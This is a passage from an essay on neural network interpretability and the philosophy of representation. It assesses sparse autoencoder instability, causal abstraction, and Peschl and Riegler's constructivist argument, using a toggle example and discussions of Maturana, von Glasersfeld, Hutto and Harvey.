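This loss doesn't depend on what the network later does with x, and its preference for few active features can favour a description that doesn't match the network. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary of six features can have one for each colour and each shape, while a dictionary of nine can have one for each combination.

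The loss favours the dictionary of nine combinations, even though the network represents colour and shape separately. Let the directions for "blue" and "square" be perpendicular and of length 1, and let x be their sum. The dictionary of six reconstructs x with two activations of 1, so S(f) = 2. The dictionary of nine has a single direction of length 1 for "blue square" and reconstructs x with one activation of √2, so S(f) ≈ 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the losses differ only because of S(f).

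Leask and colleagues compared eight sparse autoencoders for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. They moved features one at a time from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some features improved the reconstruction, which meant the smaller dictionary had been missing their information. Others made it worse because the smaller dictionary already covered their information, and adding them counted it twice. The 1,536-feature dictionary had 657 features with no close match in the 768-feature one, including one for the phrase "make sure".

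They also looked for combined features by training a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in a dictionary. It broke the feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, electricity, "German" and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. However, the parts explained only about 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein feature may include a good deal that its listed parts don't capture.

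Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and they aren't sure such a list exists. They advise researchers to try several sizes and choose one that suits the task.

### The same data with a different seed

Even at a fixed size, the features a sparse autoencoder learns depend on the random numbers its training starts with. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They used the same text in the same order for both and changed only the random seed.

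An algorithm then paired the features of the two dictionaries to maximize their overall similarity. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if it had the same match whether they compared encoders or decoders, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees, so this isn't a strict test. Even so, only 42% of the features passed. For a dictionary of about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% did.

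The share of features that appeared in only one run fell slowly with more runs, and was still about 35% with nine seeds. Some of these features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the feature paired with it in another run responded to short fragments inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the other autoencoder could have missed the legal feature.

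*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training was robust to the seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that such earlier results came from smaller dictionaries trained with a sparsity penalty. They too found more agreement between runs with the penalty than with TopK. Longer training also increased agreement, but larger dictionaries reduced it.

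In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied features that don't reappear when training is repeated with a different seed. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with a different seed. For each feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a match, defined as a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs, but most features had one in either nearly all of them or almost none. This doesn't overturn the 42%, since the model, layer and dictionary size were all different.

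Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one, to compensate for unstable features being active less often. The unstable features mostly detected surface details of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

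As a group, though, the unstable features filled much the same region of activation space in every run, so they weren't just noise. Each run apparently divided that region along different axes, which is the freedom of basis from the previous section, confined to part of the space. The region is large, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole stream, so knowing that it recurs is far less informative than a list of its features.

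Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several runs and built new dictionaries from those that recurred most. After brief training, the new dictionaries reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary ones. Pooling features across runs can therefore remove much of the instability. But agreement between runs doesn't prove that the network uses a feature. "Blue square" could turn up in every run because every run minimises the same loss.

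### Readable features in random networks

Another check is to apply the method to a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They trained sparse autoencoders on both the randomized and original versions and sampled 100 features from each.

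To score a feature, a language model described it after seeing texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether marked words in examples activated the feature. In the largest model studied, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. A control that gave a word a new random vector each time it occurred scored close to chance.

The control suggests that random networks do so well because they preserve much of each word's identity. A random network scrambles its input, but the same word starts from the same vector each time. A feature can therefore respond to the word "mango", and a description that mentions mangoes will be correct. Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each feature's activity spread over different words. In trained models, the spread grew in later layers, while in random ones the features stayed tied to one word or a few.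 The descriptions of the random networks were accurate but mostly about patterns already in the text.

Heap and colleagues claim that a good average score doesn't prove a sparse autoencoder has found something the model learned, but they don't claim that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in smaller models, and they cite a chess study in which trained networks gave much more meaningful features than random ones. They recommend routinely scoring a random network alongside the trained one and measuring how abstract the features are. This seems worth the small extra effort, since a score is hard to interpret without a baseline.

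### Matching a network to an algorithm

Probes and sparse autoencoders can read a network's states without changing them, but causal abstraction relies on interventions. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm, says which part of the network holds each variable, and checks whether changing that part has the effect the algorithm predicts.

Suppose a language model has to complete "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". One possible algorithm records in a single internal variable whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other person's name. To test whether the model uses this algorithm, we run it on another sentence, in which the person named first is the giver. We copy the state that supposedly holds the variable and insert it into the run about the mango. Under the algorithm, this makes Juana the giver, so the answer should change to "Kristi".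 Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

This test is more demanding than a probe, but someone still has to choose an algorithm and decide where in the network to look for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many of these choices would pass, using networks small enough to search exhaustively.

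One of these networks had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still give every right answer when the rest is removed, and then tried to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate. They found 85 circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent readings each. They then started instead from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where these passed every swap. They found 159 such places, including some for each algorithm.

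One unit can have two readings. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The unit computes OR if activations above 0.3 count as "on", and AND if only those above 0.7 do. Either gate can be a step towards computing XOR.

Larger networks had more readings. With two units per hidden layer, the median number of circuit readings was 38, and with five it was 910,000. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of readings, though the effect levelled off at about four gates.

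These counts exaggerate the number of rival theories. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in which units carry out the same algorithm, and they count a circuit with one superfluous connection as a new circuit. XOR also has only four different inputs, apart from some added noise, so there are few inputs on which a wrong explanation could fail. A language model receives far more varied inputs.

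They acknowledge that their networks are toys, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers. But those layers were about as small as the XOR network, so this is only weak evidence about larger models.

Méloux and colleagues take seriously the pragmatic view that having several explanations is acceptable as long as they help to predict and control the network. This seems right for many engineering tasks, but it works less well in safety testing, where people want to know what a model will do in situations nobody has tried. Two explanations that agree on every test so far may disagree in those situations.

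### When the map does the work

A distributed network may not store a variable in any particular units. Researchers therefore transform a layer's activations h into new coordinates with a reversible map φ, swap some of those coordinates, and transform the result back. Usually φ is an orthogonal matrix, which can only rotate or reflect the space. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if φ can be any reversible function, then under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task.

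Three of the assumptions are fairly mild. The possible inputs must be countable, the steps of the algorithm must fit the order of the layers, and the network must solve the task. The proof depends more on the other two. Different inputs must produce different hidden states in every layer, and for each possible output, every layer must have a hidden state that leads to it.

If every input has its own hidden state, φ can identify the input from the state and compute the value the algorithm's variable would have. After a swap, the reverse map has to return a hidden state for the rest of the network to process. Since every output can be produced by some hidden state, the reverse map can return one that produces the output the algorithm would give. The map then carries out the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to keep its inputs distinct.

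Sutter and colleagues then tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. They used small reversible neural networks as maps and applied them to Pythia models on sentences like the one about the mango. The maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map had nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Orthogonal maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task.

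The maps did well on ordinary held-out examples, but their accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from the training data. This is what one would expect if the maps had memorised how to handle particular names. A test set that differs only slightly from the training set may therefore fail to detect such memorisation.

The more common safeguard is to allow only linear maps, which are too simple to look up inputs in this way. Linear codes are also to be expected in transformers, with good reason, because each layer reads the residual stream through a matrix and can pick up a value directly if it lies along a direction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* adds that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly. The clear exceptions it mentions are in smaller networks, such as recurrent networks trained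 to repeat sequences of symbols.

Sutter and colleagues see strong evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. The two claims are compatible, because a nonlinear code could exist in a small network, or in a large model that never uses it. If large models use such codes, a linear search will miss them, but a nonlinear search may find codes that the model doesn't have. This is the dilemma in the title of their paper, and they offer no general way out of it. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so they may also add something the model lacks. Running the same search on an untrained model would help estimate how much they add.

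### Weak methods, or no fact to find

A method can give unstable answers even when a correct answer exists, so finding several readings of a network does not show that none of them is correct. Gerasimov and colleagues showed this kind of instability with artificial data. They generated activations from features they had chosen themselves, so the correct features were known, and some of these were confined to a low-dimensional region. Sparse autoencoders recovered the region but not the individual features in it, and different seeds gave different features.

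The unrestricted maps also produced a definite error. A Pythia model with random weights does not compute who gave the mango to whom, so any method that finds a perfect algorithm for this in that model is wrong. Baselines and new data can expose such errors because there is a fact about what the model computes.

The XOR networks are harder to explain away. Méloux and colleagues tried every circuit in the smallest ones, so a better search would not have reduced the number that fit. A unit that passes every test both as OR and as AND may be neither. The unit in the example above has three levels of activation, one for each possible number of active inputs, so it counts its active inputs, and either gate label leaves out part of what it does. A stricter standard, under which an explanation must account for all of a unit's states, would reject both labels and accept the description of the unit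 as a counter. Méloux and colleagues suggest moving toward such a standard.

Some choices may remain open even then. The previous section's layer without a squashing curve had no correct set of units, because any reversible mixture of them worked equally well. Méloux and colleagues compare such cases to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. We can choose how to divide a region of activation space into named parts, but our choice doesn't alter the effect of any particular change to the network.

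These results therefore give only limited support to Peschl and Riegler's case. When runs of a method disagree, nobody can be sure of having found the network's representations of things outside it. Such representations may still exist and be worth looking for. Showing otherwise would take an argument about how such systems relate to their environment, which comparing seeds or maps can't provide.

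## The argument that referential representations are the wrong thing to look for

Peschl and Riegler argue from how neural systems relate to their environment. Their chapter is the position paper of *Understanding Representation in the Cognitive Sciences*, which Riegler, Peschl and von Stein (1999) edited after a conference in Vienna. They had brains in mind at least as much as artificial networks, so a step in their argument that holds for brains may fail for a network that someone now wants to interpret.

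### Leaving reality out of the formula

They begin with Plato's prisoners, who have faced the wall of a cave all their lives and take the shadows on it for real things. They use two German words to distinguish the shadows from whatever casts them. *Realität*, or R, is the world as it is in itself. *Wirklichkeit*, or W, which they translate as "actuality", is the world as an organism constructs it from its experience and inherited dispositions. They also use W for the internal states that do the representing.

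The simplest theory is W = R, on which we perceive the world exactly as it is. The classical theory is more cautious:

W = f(R)

Here the inner state is a function of the outer one, and the function may distort. A straight stick looks bent in water, for example, but it looks bent every time, so the appearance still depends on the stick in a regular way. Peschl and Riegler also mention a version that adds the observer's properties, O, and the cultural and historical background, C, to give W = f(R, O, C). They think it is an improvement but that O and C may be hard to define. Their own formula is:

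W = f(W, E, P)

The W on the right is the system's present state, and the W on the left is its next one. E is the organism's individual background experience. In a network, E is the structure of the state space, which determines which states can follow which. The nearest equivalent in a trained network is therefore its weights. P is the perturbations that reach the system through its senses. The present state and E together allow a range of next states, and P selects one.

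R no longer appears. The environment still affects the system, but only by disturbing it, and the effect of a disturbance depends on the system's structure. The same swat, for example, affects a fly and an elephant differently. Peschl and Riegler don't deny that there is an outside world, but they hold that nobody can step outside experience to check, and that science may not need to decide the matter.

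The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the idea of a system that responds only to its own states, which they called operational closure. In *Biology of Cognition*, Maturana (1970) argued that every part of the nervous system responds only to the relative activity of nerve cells and produces only more such activity. Even a muscle movement leads back to nerve activity, because it causes a change at the senses. He concluded that the organisation of the nervous system secures "the synthesis of behavior, not a representation of the world".

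Peschl and Riegler take their standard for judging such a system from Ernst von Glasersfeld, who called his theory of knowledge radical constructivism. In *An Introduction to Radical Constructivism*, von Glasersfeld contrasts matching with fitting. Paint for a repair has to match the colour already on the wall, but a key only has to fit the lock, and keys of many shapes can open the same door. He thinks knowledge is like the key. It is viable if it works, but that doesn't make it a picture of the world. *The Radical Constructivist View of Science* uses "functional fit" as another name for viability. Peschl and Riegler use the term "functional fitness" for behaviour that fits the situation and helps the organism survive, in the broadest sense.

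With these pieces in place, their argument runs as follows:

1. On the classical view, W = f(R), each internal state refers to some state of affairs in a more or less stable way.
2. Brains and networks trained by backpropagation do not store what they know in the categories of our language.
3. In a recurrent system, where activity feeds back into earlier stages, the next internal state depends on the present one as well as on the input.
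4. The same state of the environment can therefore lead to different internal states.
5. So no stable relation of reference holds between internal states and the environment, which only modulates what the system does.
6. The purpose of representation is to generate functionally fit behaviour, which does not require an accurate map of the environment.

The argument's conclusion is that researchers no longer need to look for neurons, or groups of neurons, whose activity correlates stably with outside events. They should instead look for the mechanisms that generate adequate behaviour.

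The doubts about R matter less here than their place in the chapter suggests. Unlike the prisoner in the cave, who can't compare the shadows with the things that cast them, someone studying an image classifier can examine both the photograph and the activations and check whether they vary together. This comparison works just as well if, as a constructivist may add, the photograph belongs to the researcher's own W. Maturana even says that when people talk of representation, they are expressing a correspondence that an observer sees between nervous activity and other things. A probe measures a correspondence of that kind. Rejecting referential representation in networks therefore requires showing that the correspondence is absent, unstable or useless.

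### States without names

Peschl and Riegler call a representation linguistically transparent if it corresponds to something we could say, such as "Dogs have fur." They give several reasons not to expect such representations in a brain. It isn't clear why a brain should work with the categories of language. Very complex neural processes produce sentences, and a theory that explains this ability by sentence-like structures in the head assumes what it was meant to explain. Neuroscientists had also been unable to relate the activity of most neurons to easily described events.

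Peschl and Riegler blame backpropagation for the unreadable codes in artificial networks, and the animal codes showed why this is roughly right. But backpropagation can also produce a readable code, as it did in the family-tree network, and researchers still dispute how many neurons in a modern network have a describable meaning.

A network's units could still refer to things even if none of them corresponded to a word. In one of the animal codes, the unit for dogs and lions picks out that group as reliably as another unit might pick out dogs. A network could also have a unit for a shape that nobody has needed to name.

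Peschl and Riegler describe the classical view as requiring stable reference whether or not the states are linguistically transparent, and they present recurrence as a more important challenge to that view than the loss of transparency. The loss of transparency is a reason to expect difficulty labelling the states, but the case against reference itself rests on recurrence.

### What a toggle keeps track of

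A very small recurrent system is enough to test that argument. A toggle has one state, *s*, which is 0 or 1, and receives one input, *x*, which is also 0 or 1. Its rule is:

s′ = s XOR x

An input of 1 flips the state and an input of 0 leaves it alone, much as a push-button switch turns a lamp on and off. Starting from 0, five inputs have these effects:

| Step | Input | State before | State after | Number of 1s so far |
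|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The input is 1 at both the first and third steps, but it leads to state 1 at the first and state 0 at the third. This is the effect Peschl and Riegler describe. If each input is a fair coin toss, then from the second step on, the new state is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the input was, so a probe reading the present input from the state would do no better than guessing.

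Yet the state depends on the inputs in a perfectly regular way. Because every 1 flips it and nothing else does, after *t* steps it is:

sₜ = x₁ XOR x₂ XOR … XOR xₜ

The toggle's state is 1 exactly when the number of 1s so far is odd, so a probe for "odd" would be right every time. The state also lasts through any number of 0s, so it remains available after the inputs it depends on have gone. And if someone relies on the toggle to keep track of whether the count is odd, it can be wrong. If it misses a 1, it will give the wrong answer until it misses another.

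Recurrence therefore rules out reference to the present input in this case, but not reference in general. More generally, if a recurrent system follows fixed rules from a known starting state, its state is a function of all the input it has received so far. Histories that lead to the same state form a group, and we have to check case by case whether a group corresponds to anything of interest. In some systems, the groups will correspond to nothing we could use.

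A system can keep track of absent things only if its internal states depend on its past, the same dependence that Peschl and Riegler treat as an argument against reference. When a ball rolls behind a screen, the image that reaches the eye may be the same as if there had never been a ball. A system that keeps track of the hidden ball must be in a different internal state in the two cases, so its state cannot depend only on its present input.

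A recurrent unit's state can still track the present input. Suppose a unit follows the rule s′ = ½s + ½x and the input stays at 1. A unit that starts at 0 moves to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, while one that starts at 1 stays there. The difference between the two units halves at every step and is below 0.001 after ten. The starting state matters at first, but the unit's value soon matches the input almost exactly.

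Another gap in the argument is that one part of a system can correspond to the input even when the same input leads to different whole states. If the toggle had a second unit that copied the present input, then an input of 1 could put the whole system in state (1, 1) or (0, 1), depending on what came before, but the second unit would be 1 in both. A researcher looking for neurons that correlate with outside events would find one, and the argument about whole states is no reason to stop looking.

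Von Stein's *Does the Brain Represent the World?* poses much the same problem, with a diagram of a small automaton whose next state depends on both its input and its present state. She had earlier proposed that the system could return to a reference state before each input, so that the same input always leads to the same result. If the toggle is reset to 0 every time, for example, its next state just copies the input. She suggested that the alpha rhythm, a brain wave often recorded before an expected stimulus, might perform such a reset. She later considered this only a partial solution, because it works only for expected stimuli.

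She also grants that recurrent networks can represent patterns, and cites models that do, but she thinks the better explanation is that the concept of reference is wrong. Besides the ambiguity of states, she points out that a brain acts on its environment and so changes its own input. If no light reaches a young baby's eyes, the eyes move about until they catch something bright, and it is hard to say whether the light or the movement came first. She concludes that objects arise from stable interaction between the organism and its environment, rather than being inside or outside the organism.

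The toggle only receives inputs, but its state can influence them if someone presses the button whenever the lamp goes out. We can still tell from the state whether the number of presses is odd, because the formula holds wherever the presses come from. Acting on the environment makes a system's behaviour harder to explain, but it doesn't remove the regularities between its states and its inputs.

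### "Odd" as the observer's word

A constructivist can answer that the toggle flips or stays as it is but doesn't count anything, and that "odd" is a description we supply from outside.

*Biology of Language* (Maturana, 1978) illustrates the point with a pilot who lands in thick fog by watching the instruments. When friends congratulate the pilot on a wonderful landing, the pilot denies having landed and reports only manipulating the controls to get a certain sequence of readings. For Maturana, everything that happened in the plane followed from the structure of the plane and the pilot. "Flight" and "landing" are descriptions made by the observers on the ground, just as "odd" is a description made by whoever watches the toggle.

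This is a fair warning against crediting a toggle with a concept of number, but it also undermines the recurrence argument it is meant to defend. That argument depends on the claim that the *same* environmental state leads to different internal states, and an observer has to judge that two environmental states are the same. If descriptions from outside can't establish a relation between the system and its environment, we can't use them to show that the relation is unstable.

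We chose the word, but the toggle's final state depends on its starting state and inputs however we describe it. A toggle that starts at 0 and receives three 1s will end at 1.

The friends could also ask the pilot why that sequence of readings ended on a runway and not on a hillside. To answer, the pilot would have to mention that the altimeter's reading varied with the plane's height. Maturana comes close to this himself when he says that the same internal events would not have been a flight if the structure of the plane had not matched that of its surroundings, and that adequate behaviour results only from such a match. One can explain each movement of the controls without mentioning the ground, but Peschl and Riegler want to explain *adequate* behaviour, and behaviour is adequate only in relation to something outside the system.

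### Feedforward networks and transformers

Many trained networks are not recurrent, and Peschl and Riegler discuss them only in a footnote. They write that their point about internal states also applies to feedforward networks, but add that such a network's internal state does not influence what comes in next, because it is "shifted out" at every time step.

To add that is to concede most of the point. After training, a feedforward network computes its hidden activations as a fixed function of its input, h = g(x), so the same photograph always produces the same activations, whatever the network processed before it. This is the classical formula, W = f(R), with the photograph as R and the activations as W.

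A feedforward network doesn't necessarily refer to dogs. Two photographs of one dog differ in nearly every pixel and may produce very different activations. But a failure to find a stable state for *dog* in such a network couldn't be due to recurrence. The image classifier InceptionV1 is feedforward, and researchers have struggled to interpret it for years, so recurrence can't be the general reason why trained networks are hard to interpret.

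Peschl and Riegler could reply that a network's weights change during training, so the same photograph affects it differently in the first week than in the second. This is true, but it matters little for a trained network with fixed weights, though it matters more for brains, which keep learning throughout life.

Transformers seem closer to what they had in mind, because the same word leads to different internal states in different contexts. The activations for "bank" after "river" are not the ones for "bank" after "savings". For the token at position *n*, the state in a given layer is:

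hₙ = F(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

The state is ambiguous only if we count the last token as the whole input. If we count the entire text, the same input gives the same state, apart from small rounding errors. Dependence on context can also improve reference, because a state that distinguishes riverbanks from savings banks stands for something more specific than the word "bank" does.

Each token a transformer writes becomes part of its next input. This creates a loop, because the internal states at one step influence the input at the next. But in a standard model, a researcher can use the text and the weights to recompute whatever carries over from step to step. The model also starts each new text from the same condition, which works like von Stein's reset. A researcher can therefore replay the whole history of a transformer's state, which nobody can do with a brain.

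States can also vary with context and still have something in common. Elman (1990) trained recurrent networks on sequences, including word sequences, from which the networks learned grammatical and semantic features. He describes their internal representations as highly dependent on context but also expressing generalisations across whole classes of items. The toggle with a second unit is a simple example of how this is possible, because one part of its state carries the history while another part stays the same.

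### Adequate by what standard

Researchers who look for mechanisms that generate adequate behaviour need to know which behaviour is adequate. Peschl and Riegler's standard is fairly clear for an animal, because behaviour that doesn't fit the animal's situation can kill it. An artificial network has nothing comparable at stake, only a training loss that somebody chose.

Von Glasersfeld insists that fit, in his sense, is all or nothing. A species either survives or dies out, and only an outside observer can rank the survivors, using some other criterion such as economy or elegance. A loss, by contrast, ranks all predictions. Language models usually learn by minimising −ln p, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, but no point on this scale marks where prediction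 becomes adequate. Someone has to decide that for each use. An image classifier that is right 95% of the time might be good enough for sorting holiday photographs but not for use in a car.

Peschl and Riegler themselves criticise models of this sort, complaining of a "PacMan syndrome" in artificial life, the study of simulated organisms. Programmers fill the simulated world with things already defined as "food" or "enemy", and the organism only has to gain as much energy and lose as little health as it can. The simulation doesn't address how a creature comes to treat something as food, which is what Peschl and Riegler want to know. A classifier trained on photographs that people have labelled "dog" or "cat" has the same problem.

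They must then either say that such a classifier has no functional fitness of its own, in which case their advice doesn't apply to it, or let the designers' aims define what is adequate. In the second case, adequate behaviour means roughly that the output unit for "dog" is active when there is a dog in the photograph and inactive when there isn't. A successful classifier would therefore contain at least one unit whose activity correlates in a stable way with something outside the network, because its designers trained it to. This doesn't settle whether any hidden unit does the same.

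Language models fit the constructivist account better. They are trained to predict text, whether or not the text is true. If most documents about an event repeat the same mistake, a model that predicts the mistake will have a lower loss than one that predicts the truth. Its behaviour then matches its training data but not the world. Whether that behaviour is adequate depends on whether we judge the model as a predictor of documents or as a source of information.

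Maturana says that the aim we set for a learner gives only a direction for selection and does not specify the structure the learner will acquire. The same is true of the loss in backpropagation. The skull networks showed how much hidden units can differ when the pictures are nearly the same, so adequate behaviour alone doesn't reveal a network's internal structure.

Still, most key shapes won't open a given lock, and a more complicated lock rules out more of them. Similarly, a task may be so demanding that only a system with some kind of model of its environment can do it well, and formal proofs show this for certain kinds of capable agent. Von Glasersfeld infers from the variety of burglars' keys that fit is not the same as match, but that variety doesn't show that a key's shape carries no information about the lock.

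### From hard to find to wrong to look for

Peschl and Riegler write that since the system itself constructs its representations, it is "no wonder" that researchers have difficulty identifying referential ones in brains and artificial networks. They add, "It seems that it is simply the wrong thing to search for." Their theory leads them to expect this difficulty, and they count it as support for the theory, so they aren't inferring the absence of reference from the difficulty alone.

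The difficulty of finding referential representations is weak evidence that networks have none, because distributed codes, superposition and unstable methods make representations hard to find even when they exist. Suppose, using invented numbers, that researchers would have this much trouble with a probability of 0.9 if networks contained no referential representations, and 0.7 if networks contained them in distributed form. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should then raise the probability that there are none from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or about 56%.

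The toggle shows how looking for the wrong thing can mislead a researcher. Someone who tested only whether its state represents the present input would get chance results, however good the probe and however much data there was, and could easily conclude that the state represents nothing. A probe for "odd" would correct this mistake.

In the debate over symbols, too, researchers may have concluded that a structure was absent because they couldn't see it. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that a neural network could behave systematically only by implementing a system of symbols that combine according to rules. Frank and colleagues later claimed to have trained a network that behaved systematically without one. According to *Emergent latent symbol systems in recurrent neural networks* (2013), networks like theirs may implement a symbol system after all.

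Peschl and Riegler also separate the two issues in another passage. Their examples of the kind of system they favour include a rule-based program that Riegler built, whose rules operate only on internal cells with no assigned meaning. They conclude that rule-based systems and neural networks don't differ in principle in this respect, as long as nobody imposes a referential scheme on them. But a program made of explicit rules is far easier to interpret than a distributed network. If such a program can lack referential representations, then lacking them is different from being hard to interpret, and a network that is very hard to interpret may still have them.

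They also claim that there is no neuroscientific evidence for mechanisms that work on referential representations. Their co-editor, von Stein, does not go that far. She describes how David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex that respond selectively to certain aspects of a stimulus, which led others to suppose that cells represent things in the environment. She thinks this view is hard to sustain for single cells, but she is disputing what the evidence supports, which assumes that some evidence exists.

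To show that the search is misguided and not just difficult, Peschl and Riegler would have to establish either that referential representations can't exist in these systems or that finding them wouldn't help to explain behaviour. The argument from recurrence fails to establish the first claim. The second is more promising because it could be true even if there are stable correlations. For example, researchers have explained the behaviour of some small evolved agents in terms of their dynamics, without mentioning representations.

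*Explanation, Representation and the Dynamical Hypothesis* (2001) takes a less drastic position, which keeps the language of representation but stops using it for parts inside the system. It treats linguistic and representational structures as complex targets for a developing brain, and denies that systematic behaviour entitles us to assume the brain contains structures like those in a computer program. On this view, psychologists can still say that a child represents the ball as being behind the screen, and leave open how the child's brain does so.

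### Hutto: correctness without representation

The philosopher Daniel Hutto takes a position between the two sides. In *Cognition without representation?*, a chapter in the same volume, Hutto (1999) holds that connectionist networks can process a kind of content that has correctness conditions but isn't properly representational. On his view, a network's state can be about something, and can be incorrect, but may still not count as a representation.

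The correctness conditions come from what Hutto calls a modest biosemantics, which he explains further in a related article, *NonConceptual Content and Objectivity*. Biosemantics, the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory, derives what a biological signal is about from the function for which natural selection preserved it. A honeybee's dance varies with the location of nectar according to a regular rule, and its function is to send other bees there. If they find no nectar, something has gone wrong, however often that happens, because a thing can have a function that it rarely fulfills. For example, the function of a sperm's tail is to get it to an egg, though very few sperm reach one.

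Fodor objected that selection can't settle what such a signal is about. A frog snaps at flies, but also at any other small dark thing that moves. Where its ancestors lived, such things were usually flies, so the snapping would have been just as useful whether we say it was aimed at flies or at small dark moving things. Hutto replies that flies have priority in the explanation, because the behaviour spread by feeding frogs, and the flies provided the food.

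Hutto concedes that "fly" is our concept and not the frog's. The frog responds to something like a chance to eat. Its response can therefore be correct or incorrect, but he denies that it can be true or false, because that would require the kind of content a sentence has. His version of biosemantics is modest in this respect, since Millikan and others hoped to derive truth conditions as well.

Hutto holds that a proper representation must have objective and systematic content. Content is objective if it presents a thing as existing independently of whoever perceives it, and systematic if its parts can be recombined. He uses an example from Chrisley to illustrate the lack of both. A young infant may be able to represent its mother as behind it, because it hears her voice, and a glass as in front of it, yet be unable to represent the glass as behind it. The infant has no general idea of an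 object that could be in either place, seen or unseen.

Hutto agrees with Peschl and Riegler that much of cognition may not need representations in the full sense, and that we shouldn't read our own categories into it. But he keeps a standard that ties an internal state to something outside the system, which they wanted to give up. Maturana would object, like Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya, that a system's history plays no part in how it works now. Hutto can accept this because he uses history to decide when a state is correct, not to explain what causes it. For an artificial network, training would have to play the role that natural selection plays for bees and frogs.

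Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "represents". Many interpretability researchers would say that a state represents dogs if its function is to respond to dogs and it sometimes responds to a fox by mistake. Hutto would say that such a state has correctness conditions, but not that it represents dogs. His stricter requirement raises the testable question of whether a network can recombine what it has learned. The networks he wrote about could not, but current language models easily handle both "Kristi gave Juana a mango" and "Juana gave Kristi a mango", so at least in their output, they are much more systematic than the infant with the glass.

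## Explaining behaviour by dynamics or by training instead

Peschl and Riegler told researchers to look for the mechanisms that generate adequate behaviour. A group at the University of Sussex had already been doing something similar for years. They evolved small neural networks to control robots, then explained the robots' behaviour by how the network, body and surroundings changed together over time. Other researchers explain networks by their training. Either approach can explain a lot before researchers have to say what a hidden unit stands for.

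### Who represents what to whom

Inman Harvey (1992), in *Untimed and Misrepresented*, complained that neural network researchers had never given up the idea of the brain as a computer. He thought this had left them confused about representation, and he proposed a formula to resolve the confusion, "P is used by Q to represent R to S". For example, a blue line on a map is used by a cartographer to represent the Danube to a walker. Similarly, a programmer might use a variable called pop_size to represent the size of a population to herself and to other users.

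The input and output units of a network fit the formula because the designer has decided what they mean, but nobody has decided what the hidden units mean. Harvey allows that we can still speak of internal representations if we divide the network into parts and treat one part as Q and another as S. Researchers usually divide it into layers. But a network is only a collection of units and connections, so there are many ways to divide it, and who represents what to whom depends on the division. He concludes that an internal representation exists only relative to a division that an observer has chosen.

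Harvey's question is worth asking of any claim about a network. In the circuit Cammarata examined, there was a P (the supposed signal) and an R (the car) but no S, because Cammarata found no later neuron that read the signal. The example also suggests that Harvey gives the observer too much freedom. We can draw the boundary between parts wherever we like, but the weights determine whether anything downstream responds to a signal.

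Harvey leaves open the possibility that some representations are worth looking for. He borrows the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between problems that we can split into steps and problems that only many simultaneous processes can solve. In the second kind, the interaction of the processes is its own simplest description. Harvey compares this kind to the proof of the four-colour theorem, which took thousands of hours of computation over a huge number of special cases and which no person can survey. Parts of the brain might be like that, and he thinks we can find out which parts only by experiment.

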